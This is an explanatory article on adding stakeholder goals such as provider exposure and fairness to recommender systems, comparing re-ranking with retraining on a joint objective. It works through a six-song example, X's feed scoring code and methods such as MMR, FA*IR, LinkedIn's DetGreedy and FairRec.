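# Adding stakeholder goals to a recommender: re-ranking its output or retraining it on a joint objective

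## Recommenders, stakeholders and the two ways to add a goal

A recommender system is software that picks a few items from a large catalogue and ranks them for each user. Recommenders choose the next song on a streaming service, the posts in a social feed, the products on a shop's front page and the job candidates a recruiter sees first. Most use a model trained on past behaviour to predict what a user will click, play or buy, and show the items the model rates highest.

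The order matters to other people too. A singer whose songs never appear earns nothing from them, and a shop that never reaches the first screen may leave the marketplace. A platform that wants to take such parties into account has two main options. It can keep the trained model and adjust its ranking, or retrain the model on an objective that includes the new goal. The two sometimes give the same list, but even then they can differ a good deal in cost and in what happens when the platform later replaces the model.

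### From scores to a ranked list

The base model is the trained model that computes a relevance score $\hat{s}(u,i)$ for a user $u$ and an item $i$. The score estimates how likely the user is to want the item or act on it. The notation comes from *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (Pitoura, Stefanidis and Koutrika, 2021).

*Fairness and Diversity in Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard design, in which the model learns a list of numbers (an embedding) for every user and every item from a large table of who interacted with what. To get a relevance score, the model multiplies the user's list and the item's list entry by entry and adds up the products. The system then sorts the items by score and shows the top $K$.

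In an invented example, a music service fills four slots for one user from six candidate songs, four from a large label and two from an independent one. Each song's score is the model's estimate of the chance that this user plays it.

| Song | Label | Relevance score | Slot when sorted by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Large | 0.60 | 1 |
| A2 | Large | 0.55 | 2 |
| A3 | Large | 0.50 | 3 |
| A4 | Large | 0.45 | 4 |
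| B1 | Independent | 0.40 | none |
| B2 | Independent | 0.30 | none |

The large label's songs fill every slot. B1 misses the list by 0.05, which could easily be within the model's error, and the user is not shown the song.

### Who has a stake in the order

*Multistakeholder Recommendation*, by Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues, adapts a definition of stakeholder from management theory to mean anyone who can affect or is affected by the delivery of recommendations. It singles out the three groups most directly involved, which are the users who receive recommendations, the providers who supply the items, and the organisation that runs the platform and has its own aims, such as profit per sale. Goals can also differ within each group. For example, a platform's advertising and subscriptions teams may want different rankings.

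Some papers define stakeholders more broadly. In *De-centering the (Traditional) User*, Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025) include parties upstream of the provider, such as a songwriter who collects royalties when someone else's recording is played, and parties downstream of the user, such as the owner of a concert venue where a recommended artist might appear. They also include third parties who never interact with the system, such as an agency that enforces non-discrimination law in hiring. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) includes the people an item is about, such as a community in the news. The six-song case includes only the user, the two labels and the platform, which are enough for a conflict.

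Researchers were late to study recommenders that serve stakeholders other than the user. According to Burke and colleagues, the term "multistakeholder recommendation" dates only from 2017, although some earlier work had combined profit with accuracy. Abdollahpouri and colleagues attribute the delay to the first recommenders, which handled newsgroup posts, or suggested films and restaurants without taking any part in the sale. These systems had no seller, so researchers naturally focused on the user. Companies, meanwhile, had regularly pursued broader objectives, though they rarely discuss them. Burke and colleagues cite an unusually candid line at the bottom of a Spotify help page, which acknowledges that the cost of content may influence recommendations.

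### Why a model trained on responses leaves most of them out

Training adjusts the model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its predictions are from the recorded responses. Suppose two models predict plays equally well, but one gives independent labels a third of the slots and the other gives them none. Their loss is the same, so training does not favour the first.

Providers' interests still count, but only to the extent that users' responses reflect them. If users play a label's songs, the model will score those songs highly and the label benefits. A record of clicks doesn't show royalties, a new seller's need for a first customer, or the effect of a news feed on the people in the news. Burke and colleagues note that the usual research datasets hold little or no information about anyone except users, so even a realistic calculation of how revenue is divided among providers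 requires gathering more data.

The data also favour items that are already popular. *A Survey on Multisided Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Shafiloo, Stratigi and Stefanidis) explains that popular items generate more interactions, so the model can estimate their relevance more accurately, which in turn reinforces their visibility. A song that nobody sees collects no plays, so the next model has none to learn from. Pitoura and colleagues cite a study of the listening records of 330,000 users of one music service, in which female artists accounted for 25% of the music played. That figure can't separate the influence of earlier recommendations from that of listeners' tastes or the make-up of the catalogue, but a model trained on those records starts from the 25% share whatever produced it.

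### Measuring what each side gets

A platform cannot make anyone press play. What it controls is visibility, as *Breaking User-Centric Agency* (2026) observes, and so most work on providers measures exposure, the attention that an item or provider receives. People look mainly at the top of a list. A common convention therefore gives the item at rank $k$ the position weight

$$w(k) = \frac{1}{\log_2(1+k)}$$

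which comes to 1 for the first slot, 0.631 for the second, 0.5 for the third and 0.431 for the fourth. A provider's exposure is the sum of the weights of the slots that its items occupy. Sorted by score, the six-song case gives the large label 2.562 and the independent label zero.

The logarithm approximates how much attention users give each position. Pitoura and colleagues describe a more general version in which each position's weight is the fraction of users who examine it. Zhao and colleagues use a cruder measure, the number of users whose lists contain the item, regardless of its position. Discounting by position can turn a small gap in scores into a large one. In a ten-item example from Pitoura and colleagues, two groups have average scores of 0.35 and 0.33, but discounting each score by its position puts the second group 25% behind.

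The same discount serves to measure quality for the user. Multiply each item's relevance by its position weight and add up the results to get the discounted cumulative gain, or DCG:

$$\mathrm{DCG} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w(k)\,\mathrm{rel}(k)$$

The list A1, A2, A3, A4 has a DCG of about 1.391. Dividing a list's DCG by the DCG of the best possible order gives the normalised version, NDCG, which runs from 0 to 1. If the six scores are right, no other list has a higher DCG, so the list sorted by score has an NDCG of exactly 1. Researchers usually compute NDCG from responses they held back from training, and a list sorted by score then generally falls short of 1 because the scores contain errors. A drop in NDCG measured against the model's own scores is therefore a loss only to the extent that those scores are right.

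If B1 replaces A4 in the fourth slot, position-weighted relevance falls to 1.369, an NDCG of about 0.985, and the independent label's exposure rises from zero to 0.431. Using B2 instead would give the label the same exposure but lower relevance to 1.326, so B2 has no advantage on either measure.

There are 360 ways to fill the four slots from six songs, and most of them are worse in this way than some other list. The remaining outcomes form the Pareto frontier, where neither goal can improve without the other getting worse. Both the original list and the one with B1 in fourth place lie on it. Arithmetic can rule out B2 in the fourth slot, but somebody has to decide whether 0.431 of exposure for a small label is worth 0.022 of relevance to the listener.

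### One formula for each approach

The retraining approach puts the decision into the loss. Zhao and colleagues write the general form for fairness, and it carries over to any stakeholder goal:

$$\min_{\theta}\; L_{\mathrm{rec}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\mathrm{goal}}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, including the embeddings. $L_{\mathrm{rec}}$ is the ordinary prediction loss, $L_{\mathrm{goal}}$ is a penalty that grows as the recommender falls further short of the stakeholder goal, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. This is a joint objective, and the literature calls the approach in-processing. It changes the scores themselves, so after such training B1 might score 0.47, and an ordinary sort by score would place it fourth.

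A re-ranking layer, or post-processing in the literature's term, keeps $\theta$ fixed and searches over lists:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} w(k)\,\hat{s}(u,\pi_k) + \lambda\, G(\pi)$$

In this formula, $\pi$ is a candidate list, $\pi_k$ is the item in its $k$-th slot, and $G(\pi)$ measures how well the list serves the goal, for example by the independent label's exposure. B1 still scores 0.40, but the layer moves it up if $\lambda$ is large enough.

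Although the formulas look alike, $\lambda$ means something different in each. In the first, it sets the trade-off between prediction error and a penalty over the whole training set, and its effect on any one list is hard to predict. In the second, it sets the trade-off between relevance and exposure within a single list, so an engineer can change it and quickly see the result. Both approaches also have a stricter version that replaces the weighted term with a hard limit, such as a minimum exposure for small labels.

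A third family of methods, called pre-processing, changes the data before training. Shafiloo and colleagues list several versions, such as adding synthetic ratings for rarely played items, raising the share of women artists in music data, and duplicating minority providers' records. Any existing model can then train on the altered data. However, according to Zhao and colleagues, the edits may also remove information the model needs, which leaves the trade-off between accuracy and fairness uncertain. Pre-processing also helps less when the imbalance arises later, in the ranking step. For example, better data can raise B1's score by a few hundredths of a point but still leave it in fifth place.

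The surveys broadly agree on how the two main approaches compare. Zhao and colleagues write that in-processing gives more control over the trade-off, but its methods may fit only one kind of model. Post-processing works with any model, but it can only rearrange the base model's output, so it may be able to do little if that output is extremely skewed. These are general judgments about families of methods, and they don't establish how large the difference is on a given platform.

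### Where the line blurs

The tidy division assumes one model with one score. Large platforms often have many predictions and combine them by hand. X, the social network that used to be Twitter, is the best-documented case. In the documentation that X (2026) published with the code of its For You feed, a model predicts the probability of fifteen separate actions for each post, among them a like, a reply, a repost, a block and a report. A simple formula then turns them into one number:

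$$\text{score} = \sum_{a} \text{weight}_a \times P(a)$$

Further steps reduce the scores of repeated posts by the same author and adjust the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) examined the 2025 version of X's code. In that version, the default settings multiply the score of a reply from an account the user doesn't follow by 0.75 twice, which reduces it to 0.5625 of the score computed from the model's predictions.

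Those multipliers are clearly a re-ranking layer. The weights are harder to classify. Like a re-ranking layer, they sit outside the trained model, so changing them changes the feed without retraining. But they don't rearrange an earlier ranking, because a post has only fifteen probabilities and no position until the sum is computed. A weight can also serve a stakeholder even if no one labels it that way. For example, one of the fifteen actions is following the post's author, which is a user's response but also benefits a provider. A larger weight on it favours posts that win followers for their authors.

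Platforms tend to change such weights frequently, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted in 2023. X added its working values to the public code on August 13, 2026, according to Antipov (2026), *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, X user Mick's own reading of the successive releases, reports that the weight on a predicted "not interested" response changed four times, from −43.2 in August to −55.72 by December.

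A goal can also move from re-ranking into the model. Bekavac and Mayer found that X's 2023 code multiplied the scores of authors with the paid blue checkmark by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. Those boosts no longer run in the 2025 code, where the checkmark is one of the ranking model's inputs and its influence can't be determined from the released code. This still isn't a joint objective, because a model trained to predict engagement will use the checkmark only as far as it helps the prediction. As a practical test, a goal belongs with re-ranking if an engineer could remove it by editing a number, as with X's weights and multipliers, and is in the model if removing it would require retraining.

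## Choosing the stage of the pipeline at which to act

A large recommender builds its list in several steps, so an engineer adding a stakeholder goal also has to decide which step to change. *From Models to Systems* (Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual sequence, and Meta, LinkedIn, Pinterest and Spotify appear to use variants of it. Retrieval cuts a catalogue of millions of items to hundreds or thousands of candidates. Several models then each predict one action for every candidate, such as a click or a job application, and a weighted sum combines the predictions into one score. Platforms such as X then apply re-ranking rules and final filters. Some newer systems replace the whole sequence with a single model, but in systems that keep it, each step can only use the items that the previous step passed on.

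### Retrieval limits every later step

Retrieval has to use little computation per item because it covers the whole catalogue. The usual method computes an embedding for every item in advance and then looks up the items whose embeddings best match the user's. A ranking model is slower and more accurate. It often processes the user's data and the item's data together, so the computation it needs grows with every item it scores.

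Suppose retrieval returns 500 candidates for a user, and only 5 of them come from small providers. A re-ranking rule that reserves 3 of 10 slots for small providers has to take 3 of those 5. If the best three rank 60th, 150th and 240th by relevance, the rule still puts them on the first screen. Another small provider may have an item that would have ranked 8th, but the rule can't use it if retrieval left it out. An engineer who then measures the drop in relevance will probably blame the quota, even though better retrieval might have filled the same quota with almost no drop.

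Acting on retrieval can widen this choice, for example by reserving 50 of the 500 places for small providers. It can't guarantee that any of them reach the screen, because scoring may still rank all 50 below tenth. Another option is to add a source of candidates. According to X's documentation, its For You feed has two main sources: recent posts from accounts the user follows, and a similarity search across posts from everyone else. An author with few followers therefore depends almost entirely on the similarity search.

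Retrieval can also disadvantage groups of users, but fairness gets little attention at this stage. Hsu and colleagues measure retrieval quality by the expected value of the best item found, and show that a group with worse retrieval can get worse recommendations even if every later step is perfect. They add that a separate engineering team may run retrieval, and that teams often tune it for a single outcome, such as clicks.

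### How much retrieval can lose

Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2021), in *On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems*, studied systems in which several cheap retrieval models, which they call nominators, each propose one item from an assigned pool, and a ranker picks among the proposals. They measured regret, the difference in reward between the best item in the catalogue and the item the system recommends. It splits into two parts:

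$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{nominators}} + R_{\text{ranker}}$$

Nominator regret is the gap between the best item in the catalogue and the best candidate. Ranker regret is the gap between the best candidate and the item the ranker picks. For a given set of candidates, a better ranker can reduce only ranker regret.

The experiments used synthetic data and a task built from Amazon product reviews, in which about one option in ten earned a reward. To imitate the simpler models that retrieval requires, each nominator used a random subset of the features, while the ranker used all of them. The two-stage systems did much better than single models with the same restricted features, and they improved with more nominators. On the Amazon task, most of the regret came from retrieval when there were few nominators, and from the ranker when there were many.

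Part of that improvement would occur even if the nominators chose at random. When one item in ten is good, ten nominators choosing at random from separate pools will propose at least one good item about 65% of the time, since $1-0.9^{10}\approx 0.65$. A small provider's relevant items could be much rarer. If they were one in a hundred, ten random proposals would include at least one of them less than 10% of the time, so retrieving a few more items may do little for such a provider.

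The paper is best known for a theoretical result. According to its abstract, independently trained nominators can perform on par with random recommendations. The proof rests on small examples. In one, three items have average rewards of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The first nominator's pool contains only the first item, so it always proposes that one. The second nominator chooses between the other two, using a linear model whose limited features represent the first item as the exact opposite of the third. To predict a reward of 1 for the third item, the model would have to predict −1 for the first.

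If the second nominator trains on data about all three items, its best compromise is to predict 0.375 for the third item. It correctly predicts 0.5 for the second, so it proposes that one. The ranker then chooses between rewards of 0.25 and 0.5, and the best item never reaches it, however much data the system collects. The trained system therefore earns at most 0.5 in this example, while picking one of the three items at random would earn 0.583 on average.

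Training the second nominator only on its own pool fixes the problem. But in a companion example with four items, training on the nominator's own pool fails and training on everything works, so neither method always works. The formal result is that average regret need not shrink to zero as data accumulate, which is also true of random recommendation. This shows that failure is possible but not that it is common. Hron and colleagues use linear models in their examples, describe the division into pools as essentially adversarial, and had no production system to test. Separate training is much less of a problem for the ranker, whose usual performance guarantees can carry over to whatever candidates it receives.

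As a remedy, they had the system learn which nominator should specialise in which items. On a 100-item version of the Amazon data, this found more of the relevant items than a random division in most settings, though apparently not with the smallest training set. A platform could apply this to small providers by giving them a nominator of their own, which would guarantee them a place among the candidates. The three-item example is a reason to train that nominator only on small providers' items, so that it doesn't use its limited capacity to fit other providers' items. This would be difficult because small providers have few interactions to train on.

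### What scoring can change

Scoring determines how the remaining candidates compare, and a joint objective usually acts at this stage. Retraining can move a small label's song above a rival, but it can't easily guarantee the mix of items in a list, because most ranking models score each item separately.

X's documentation describes this separation explicitly. The ranking model, Phoenix, is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. It scores each post against the user's history, and its design prevents it from comparing the post with other candidates. A post's score is therefore the same whatever else is in the batch, so X can store and reuse it. But an author's fifth post also isn't scored lower for being the fifth. Training could raise small authors' scores until they filled three slots in ten on average, but guaranteeing them three in every list of ten requires a step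 that works on the whole list.

A scoring model can also predict new outcomes. In October 2026 Elon Musk said that X was developing models to better predict how long users view a post and whether they finish reading it, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). This might help people who write long posts, but only if users are likely to read them.

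### Combining predictions, and how fair models make an unfair system

The weights in the sum are easy to change, but an ordinary weight applies to every item, so engineers can't use it to single out small providers unless they add a condition. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code X released in August 2026, describes one such condition. When the user and the person who wrote an original post follow each other, the weight on a predicted reply rises from 5 to 20. This adds 1.5 points to the post's score if the predicted chance of a reply is 10%, but only 0.15 if it is 1%.

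Applying the same weights to everyone can also be unfair to users. Hsu and colleagues explain this with job recommendations, where one group of users might mainly want jobs that look interesting enough to click on, while another mainly wants jobs worth applying for. In the invented case below, group A puts a weight of 0.8 on clicks and 0.2 on applications, and group B does the reverse.

| Job | Chance of click | Chance of application | Value to group A | Value to group B | Score with equal weights |
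|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Both models are exactly right for both groups, so auditing either one would reveal nothing wrong. Yet with equal weights everyone gets the first job, and group B would be better off with the second. Changing the weights doesn't solve this, because the first job wins whenever clicks carry more than a third of the total weight, and below that everyone gets the second job, which is worse for group A. Separate weights for each group would work, but platforms commonly avoid them because treating people differently by demographic group raises discrimination concerns.

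For users who look identical to the platform apart from their group, Hsu and colleagues prove that the average gap in utility between groups 0 and 1 is at most

$$\sum_k \mathbb{E}\Big[\,|\alpha^*_k(1)-\alpha^*_k(0)|\,|Y_k-f_k| + |\alpha_k-\alpha^*_k(0)|\,f_k + |\alpha_k-\alpha^*_k(1)|\,f_k\Big]$$

Here $f_k$ is the predicted chance of action $k$, $Y_k$ records whether it happens, $\alpha_k$ is the platform's weight on it, and $\alpha^*_k(g)$ is the weight that matches the preferences of group $g$. Better models shrink the first term. The other two measure how far the platform's weights are from what each group wants, a mismatch that better prediction can't remove. The formula gives only an upper limit on the gap, so it identifies possible sources without showing that the gap is large.

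The proposed remedy leaves the models unchanged and searches for better weights by trying different settings on users and maximising total benefit minus the gap between groups. In the two-job case, that search could only change which group is poorly served. The analysis covers a single recommendation to a user and explicitly excludes providers, but they can be poorly served in the same way. In the earlier example, the six song scores could be perfectly accurate for both labels, and the independent label would still get no exposure.

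### Re-ranking rules and final filters at X

Re-ranking is the first step that can use the whole list. X's adjustment for repeated authors is an example. The code, as skills.sh's *x algo scoring* quotes it, multiplies each score by

$$m(p) = (1-f)\,d^{\,p} + f$$

where $p$ is 0 for the author's first post, 1 for the second and so on. The decay $d$ is 0.5 and the floor $f$ is 0.25 in the August configuration, as Antipov reports. The first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75%, and no post falls below 25%. If one author has three posts that each score 1.0 and a rival has one that scores 0.6, the rival's post moves from fourth place to third. The rule spreads exposure among authors, but the rival could just as well be a celebrity as a newcomer.

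Another rule is aimed at small authors. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, it can lift one post with fewer than 1,000 views, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around slot 15 or 16. Under the logarithmic convention, slot 15 carries a quarter of the first slot's weight. Mick, who read a later release, puts the follower limit at 50,000 and says that X now tries such posts only on people who read their language. The rule is in effect a quota of one, and like the quota of three, it works only if retrieval has found a suitable post.

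Unlike scores, filters can ensure that a certain kind of item doesn't appear. They are therefore the natural place for legal limits, and the August code includes one for Brazil's 2026 elections. But a filter can't favour anyone, since the slot it frees goes to whatever comes next. X's May documentation lists ten filters before scoring, including ones for duplicates, old posts and muted words, and two after selection, one of which removes deleted posts, spam and violent material.

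Filters late in the pipeline can undo changes made at earlier stages. In the August version, X selects 50 posts to fill a feed of 35 because it expects to lose some to visibility checks. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts 26 checks that apply only when the user doesn't follow the author, and new authors are the most likely to face them because they have few followers. A check can remove a post that the small-author rule has just boosted. The step that inserts advertisements may then reorder the remaining posts to keep some of them away from ads. To know how much exposure a provider receives, a platform therefore has to measure it in the feed the user gets.

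### Has X removed most of its heuristics?

X first released this code on January 20, 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The documentation for the May update states, "We have eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics from the system." A heuristic here is a rule that people write by hand instead of leaving the model to learn it. The same document describes the following parts:

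| Stage | Learned from data | Set by people |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Similarity between users and posts | A separate source for followed accounts |
| Early filters | None | Ten filters |
| Scoring | Fifteen action probabilities | Which actions to predict |
| Combination | None | Fifteen weights |
| Re-ranking | None | Adjustments for repeated authors and unfollowed accounts |
| Final filters | Classifiers for spam and policy violations | What to remove |

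The first half of the claim, about the model's inputs, is plausible. X says that the transformer learns relevance from each user's engagement history, with no manually designed features for content. The claim about "most heuristics" is harder to check because the documentation doesn't list what X removed. X replaced the model but kept at least two old rules at the same values. According to *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, the company's earlier code already had the 0.75 multiplier for accounts the user doesn't follow and the sequence of 100%, 62.5% and 43.75% for repeated authors.

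The August code weights about sixty predictions, adds them up, and then applies five adjustments. Some of the increase since May may reflect fuller disclosure. X now uses the transformer to predict users' behaviour, but people still set by hand how much each predicted action counts and how much help a small author gets.

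## Building a re-ranking layer

X's re-ranking rules multiply scores by fixed numbers, and nobody can easily predict how much exposure a given group of authors will get. Researchers have usually started with the outcome they want, such as a minimum share of exposure, and looked for a procedure that produces it with the least loss of relevance.

If the music service in the six-song case reserves one of its four slots for the independent label, it loses the least relevance by making the swap described earlier, which puts B1 in fourth place instead of A4. The label then gets 16.8% of the exposure, and total relevance falls by 1.5%.

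The service could get the same list without a quota by adding a bonus to both of the label's scores and sorting as usual. Any bonus between 0.05 and 0.10 works. With a bonus of 0.07, B1 rises to 0.47 and lands between A3 at 0.50 and A4 at 0.45, while B2 reaches only 0.37 and stays off the list.

The quota and the bonus give different results for a listener who cares less for independent music. If the model scores both independent songs at 0.10 for this listener, the quota still fills the last slot with one of them, and relevance drops by 10.8%. The bonus leaves both out. A quota fixes the exposure, however much relevance is lost. A bonus limits that loss, because it never lifts a song above one that scores more than 0.07 higher, but the exposure then varies.

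### Greedy selection that rewards variety

One family of methods comes from search engines, where a vague query can have several meanings and a good results page covers more than one. Carbonell and Goldstein introduced the best-known version, maximal marginal relevance (MMR), in 1998. As Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues (2017), in *FA\*IR*, describe the approach, it combines relevance with a penalty for adding an item too similar to one higher up. The usual formula fills the list one slot at a time, each time choosing the item $i$ with the highest value of

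$$\lambda\,\hat{s}(u,i) - (1-\lambda)\max_{j\in S}\mathrm{sim}(i,j)$$

where $S$ is the set of items chosen so far and the similarity runs from 0 to 1. Here $\lambda$ is the weight on relevance, so a higher value means less variety.

If two songs count as fully similar when they share a label and as completely different otherwise, and $\lambda$ is 0.93, MMR picks A1 first. Every other song from the large label then carries a penalty of about 0.075 points of relevance. A2 and A3 still beat B1, but A4 drops to 0.375 and B1 takes the last slot. Any $\lambda$ between about 0.91 and 0.95 has this effect. Once both labels are on the list, all the remaining songs carry the same penalty, so MMR won't favor a second independent song however low $\lambda$ is.

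Explicit query aspect diversification, or xQuAD, uses named categories instead of pairwise similarity. *Incorporating System-Level Objectives into Recommender Systems* (2019) adapts it to popular and less popular items. At each step it picks the item $v$ with the highest

$$P(v\mid u) + \lambda\,P(v,S'\mid u)$$

The first term is the base model's estimate of the user's interest, and the second is a bonus for adding something the list lacks. *Managing Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems with Personalized Re-ranking* (2019) makes the bonus depend on how much interest each user has shown in less popular items, since promoting those items equally to everyone may work poorly for some users.

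Suppose the bonus is 0.3 times the share of a listener's past plays that went to independent labels. B1 then gets a bonus of 0.075 for a listener with a 25% share, which is enough for fourth place, but only 0.015 for a listener with a 5% share, which is not. This protects people who dislike obscure music, but it also means independent songs get no bonus for listeners who never played any because the old system never showed them any.

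Greedy methods need little computation. Filling 10 slots from 500 candidates takes about 5,000 evaluations of the formula. MMR needs a measure of similarity, and xQuAD needs a category for every item. Neither guarantees a provider any particular share, because a large enough gap in relevance will outweigh the bonus.

### A minimum at every depth

A recruiter may look at five names or fifty, and a list could meet an overall quota with every candidate from a disadvantaged group at the bottom. Zehlike and colleagues therefore set a minimum for that group in every prefix of the list, meaning the first name, the first two, the first three and so on.

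Their method, FA\*IR, compares each prefix with a lottery in which every slot has a probability $p$ of going to the protected group. A prefix of length $k$ with $x$ protected candidates passes if

$$\sum_{j=0}^{x}\binom{k}{j}p^{\,j}(1-p)^{k-j} > \alpha$$

The left side is the chance that the lottery would produce $x$ or fewer protected candidates. With $p=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.1$, a ranking passes if its first three names include no protected candidate, because the lottery would do this 12.5% of the time, but it fails if the first four include none, because the chance is then only 6.25%. The group must have at least one candidate in the first four places, two in the first seven and three in the first nine.

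The algorithm computes these minimums in advance and sorts the protected candidates and everyone else into separate queues. It then fills the list from the top, taking the best protected candidate when the next slot would otherwise break the minimum, and the best candidate from either queue when it wouldn't.

With these settings, the six-song case again gives A1, A2, A3, B1. However, the group's actual share can be lower than $p$. With $p=0.25$, the test requires no independent song until the ninth slot, because eight slots without one would still happen by chance just over 10% of the time. A platform that promised small labels "at least 25%" because it had set $p=0.25$ could show none of their songs in a four-song list.

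When a long list is tested at many prefixes, even a ranking produced by a fair lottery will probably fail at least one test. Zehlike and colleagues correct for this with a stricter significance level. For a list of 100 with $p=0.5$, they lower $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.0207, so the first protected candidate must appear by sixth place instead of fourth.

FA\*IR provably meets every minimum if enough protected candidates are available, keeps each group in order of score, and passes over better-scoring candidates no more than the minimums require. The running time grows with $n + k\log k$ for $n$ candidates and $k$ slots, so speed is rarely an obstacle. The method requires data on who belongs to the protected group, and it handles only one such group.

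### LinkedIn Talent Search

The best-documented deployment of prefix minimums is in LinkedIn Recruiter, which employers use to search LinkedIn's members for people to hire. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) replaces the statistical test with a simpler rule. If group $a$ has a target share $p_a$, the first $k$ results should contain at least $\lfloor p_a k\rfloor$ of its members ($p_a k$ rounded down) and at most $\lceil p_a k\rceil$ (rounded up).

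LinkedIn chose an algorithm called DetGreedy to apply the rule. At each position, if any group is about to fall below its minimum, DetGreedy takes the highest-scoring candidate from such a group. Otherwise it takes the highest-scoring candidate from any group still below its maximum. With a 25% target for the independent label, the minimum first reaches one at the fourth slot, so DetGreedy places B1 there. FA\*IR needed $p=0.5$ to produce the same list.

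DetGreedy always meets the minimums with up to three groups but can fail with four. Suppose two groups have targets of 40%, two have targets of 10%, and the top scorers are in the two small groups. Those candidates take the first two places. The top three must include someone from each large group, but only one place is left. Geyik and colleagues also give a slower algorithm, DetConstSort, which can revise earlier choices and provably avoids this failure, though LinkedIn didn't need it for gender.

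For each search, the system counts the members who match the recruiter's criteria and uses their gender split as the target. If 60% of qualified candidates are women, women should make up about 60% of the results down to any point in the list. The gender labels are inferred. LinkedIn ranks the matches with one model, ranks the candidates that model keeps with a second, and applies DetGreedy after each. A re-ranking rule can only use the candidates that earlier steps pass on, so LinkedIn's first use of DetGreedy corrects the balance before the second model ranks them.

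In 2018, LinkedIn tested the system for three weeks on hundreds of thousands of Recruiter users. A random half saw re-ranked results, and the rest saw candidates sorted by a model trained to predict successful hires. Geyik and colleagues call a search representative if no gender falls below its minimum at any depth. Re-ranking raised the proportion of representative searches from 33% to 95%.

They also measured skew, the logarithm of a group's actual share of the top 100 divided by its target share. For the worse-off gender in each search, average skew went from −0.259 to −0.011. With natural logarithms, as the definition specifies, this means that the group had typically been getting about 77% of its target and now got 99%. (The paper's own worked example seems to use base 10, which would make the starting point 55%.)

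The number of messages recruiters sent and the number candidates accepted didn't change significantly, and LinkedIn extended the system to all Recruiter users. This is good evidence that representative results didn't discourage recruiters from using the system. It's weaker evidence that the results helped women, because the published message counts are totals and don't show who received the messages or who got hired.

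LinkedIn chose re-ranking mostly for practical reasons. It expected its models to keep changing, and a separate re-ranking service could work with any of them. Other rules also altered the list after scoring, for example by removing people who already worked at the recruiter's company, and these could have undone a correction made inside the model. Geyik and colleagues still regard changes to training as complementary to re-ranking, which they describe as a "fail-safe".

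### Choosing probabilities instead of a list

Quotas can only allocate whole slots. If the music service wants to give the independent label 10% of exposure, no single list can achieve that, because fourth place already provides 16.8%. Singh and Joachims solve this in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (2018) by assigning probabilities to rankings. In the six-song case, the service could show the list with B1 about 60% of the time and the original list otherwise. The label would then get 10% of exposure on average, and average relevance would fall by 0.9%.

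Real lists have far too many possible orders to consider individually, so the method uses a table $P$ in which $P_{ij}$ is the probability that item $i$ appears at rank $j$. It then solves

$$\max_P \sum_i\sum_j P_{ij}\,u_i\,w(j)$$

where $u_i$ is the item's expected relevance. Every row and every column of $P$ must add up to 1, so that each item has a place and each place has an item. Fairness enters as further equations that are linear in $P$. The whole problem is then a linear program, a type for which standard software finds the exact optimum.

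A procedure called the Birkhoff–von Neumann decomposition turns the table into a weighted mixture of ordinary rankings, and the system draws one at random to show the user. Singh and Joachims suggest tying the draw to the user's identity, so that someone who repeats a search gets the same order.

The equations can express several ideas of fairness. Singh and Joachims try equal average exposure for each group, exposure proportional to average relevance, and expected clicks proportional to average relevance. Their main example has three male job applicants with relevances of 0.81, 0.80 and 0.79 and three female applicants with 0.78, 0.77 and 0.76. Sorting by relevance gives the men 64% of the exposure, although their average relevance is only 0.03 higher. Equalising exposure lowers DCG by only 0.4%. But that constraint ignores relevance, so it would produce the same ranking if the women's scores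 were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. Roughly every other place would then go to someone whom almost no employer wanted.

Proportional exposure avoids this, though it sometimes has no solution. Even if all three men come first, they get only 1.8 times the women's exposure, so no order of the six can match a relevance ratio of three to one.

Whichever constraint a platform chooses, the guarantee holds only on average, so any single ranking can still put one group entirely at the bottom. This hardly matters for songs, which a service recommends millions of times. It matters more for job applicants, who may be ranked only once for a given job.

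Computing time is the main practical obstacle. The table has $N^2$ entries for $N$ candidates, and Geyik and colleagues thought this too slow for a live search engine. According to *Learning to Re-rank with Constrained Meta-Optimal Transport* (2023), the linear program takes time proportional to $N^3$. The decomposition can take even longer, about $N^5$ steps according to *Towards Efficient Pareto-optimal Utility-Fairness between Groups in Repeated Rankings* (2024), which also describes an alternative by Kletti and colleagues that takes about $N^2\log N$. For 500 candidates, the alternative reduces roughly 30 trillion steps to 2 million, ignoring constant factors. A platform can also shrink the table to the positions it will show, as *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) does.

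### Sharing exposure across all users

Guaranteeing the independent label a slot in every list is wasteful if half the listeners dislike its music. The label needs a certain number of listeners in total, and the service can recommend its songs to those most likely to enjoy them. This requires coordinating the lists of many listeners.

*FairRec* (Patro, Biswas and colleagues, 2020) treats the task as dividing goods among people. With $m$ customers, $k$ slots each and $n$ products, it makes $\lfloor mk/n\rfloor$ copies of each product, the number of appearances each would get in an equal split. Customers take turns receiving their highest-scoring product that still has copies left, and nobody gets the same product twice. When the copies run out, or a customer already has every product with copies left, another round fills the empty slots with each customer's highest-scoring products, with no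 limit on copies.

At least $n-k$ products are guaranteed their full equal share, and every product appears at least once. There is also a guarantee that no customer would prefer another customer's list to their own, according to the predicted scores, after one item is removed from the other list.

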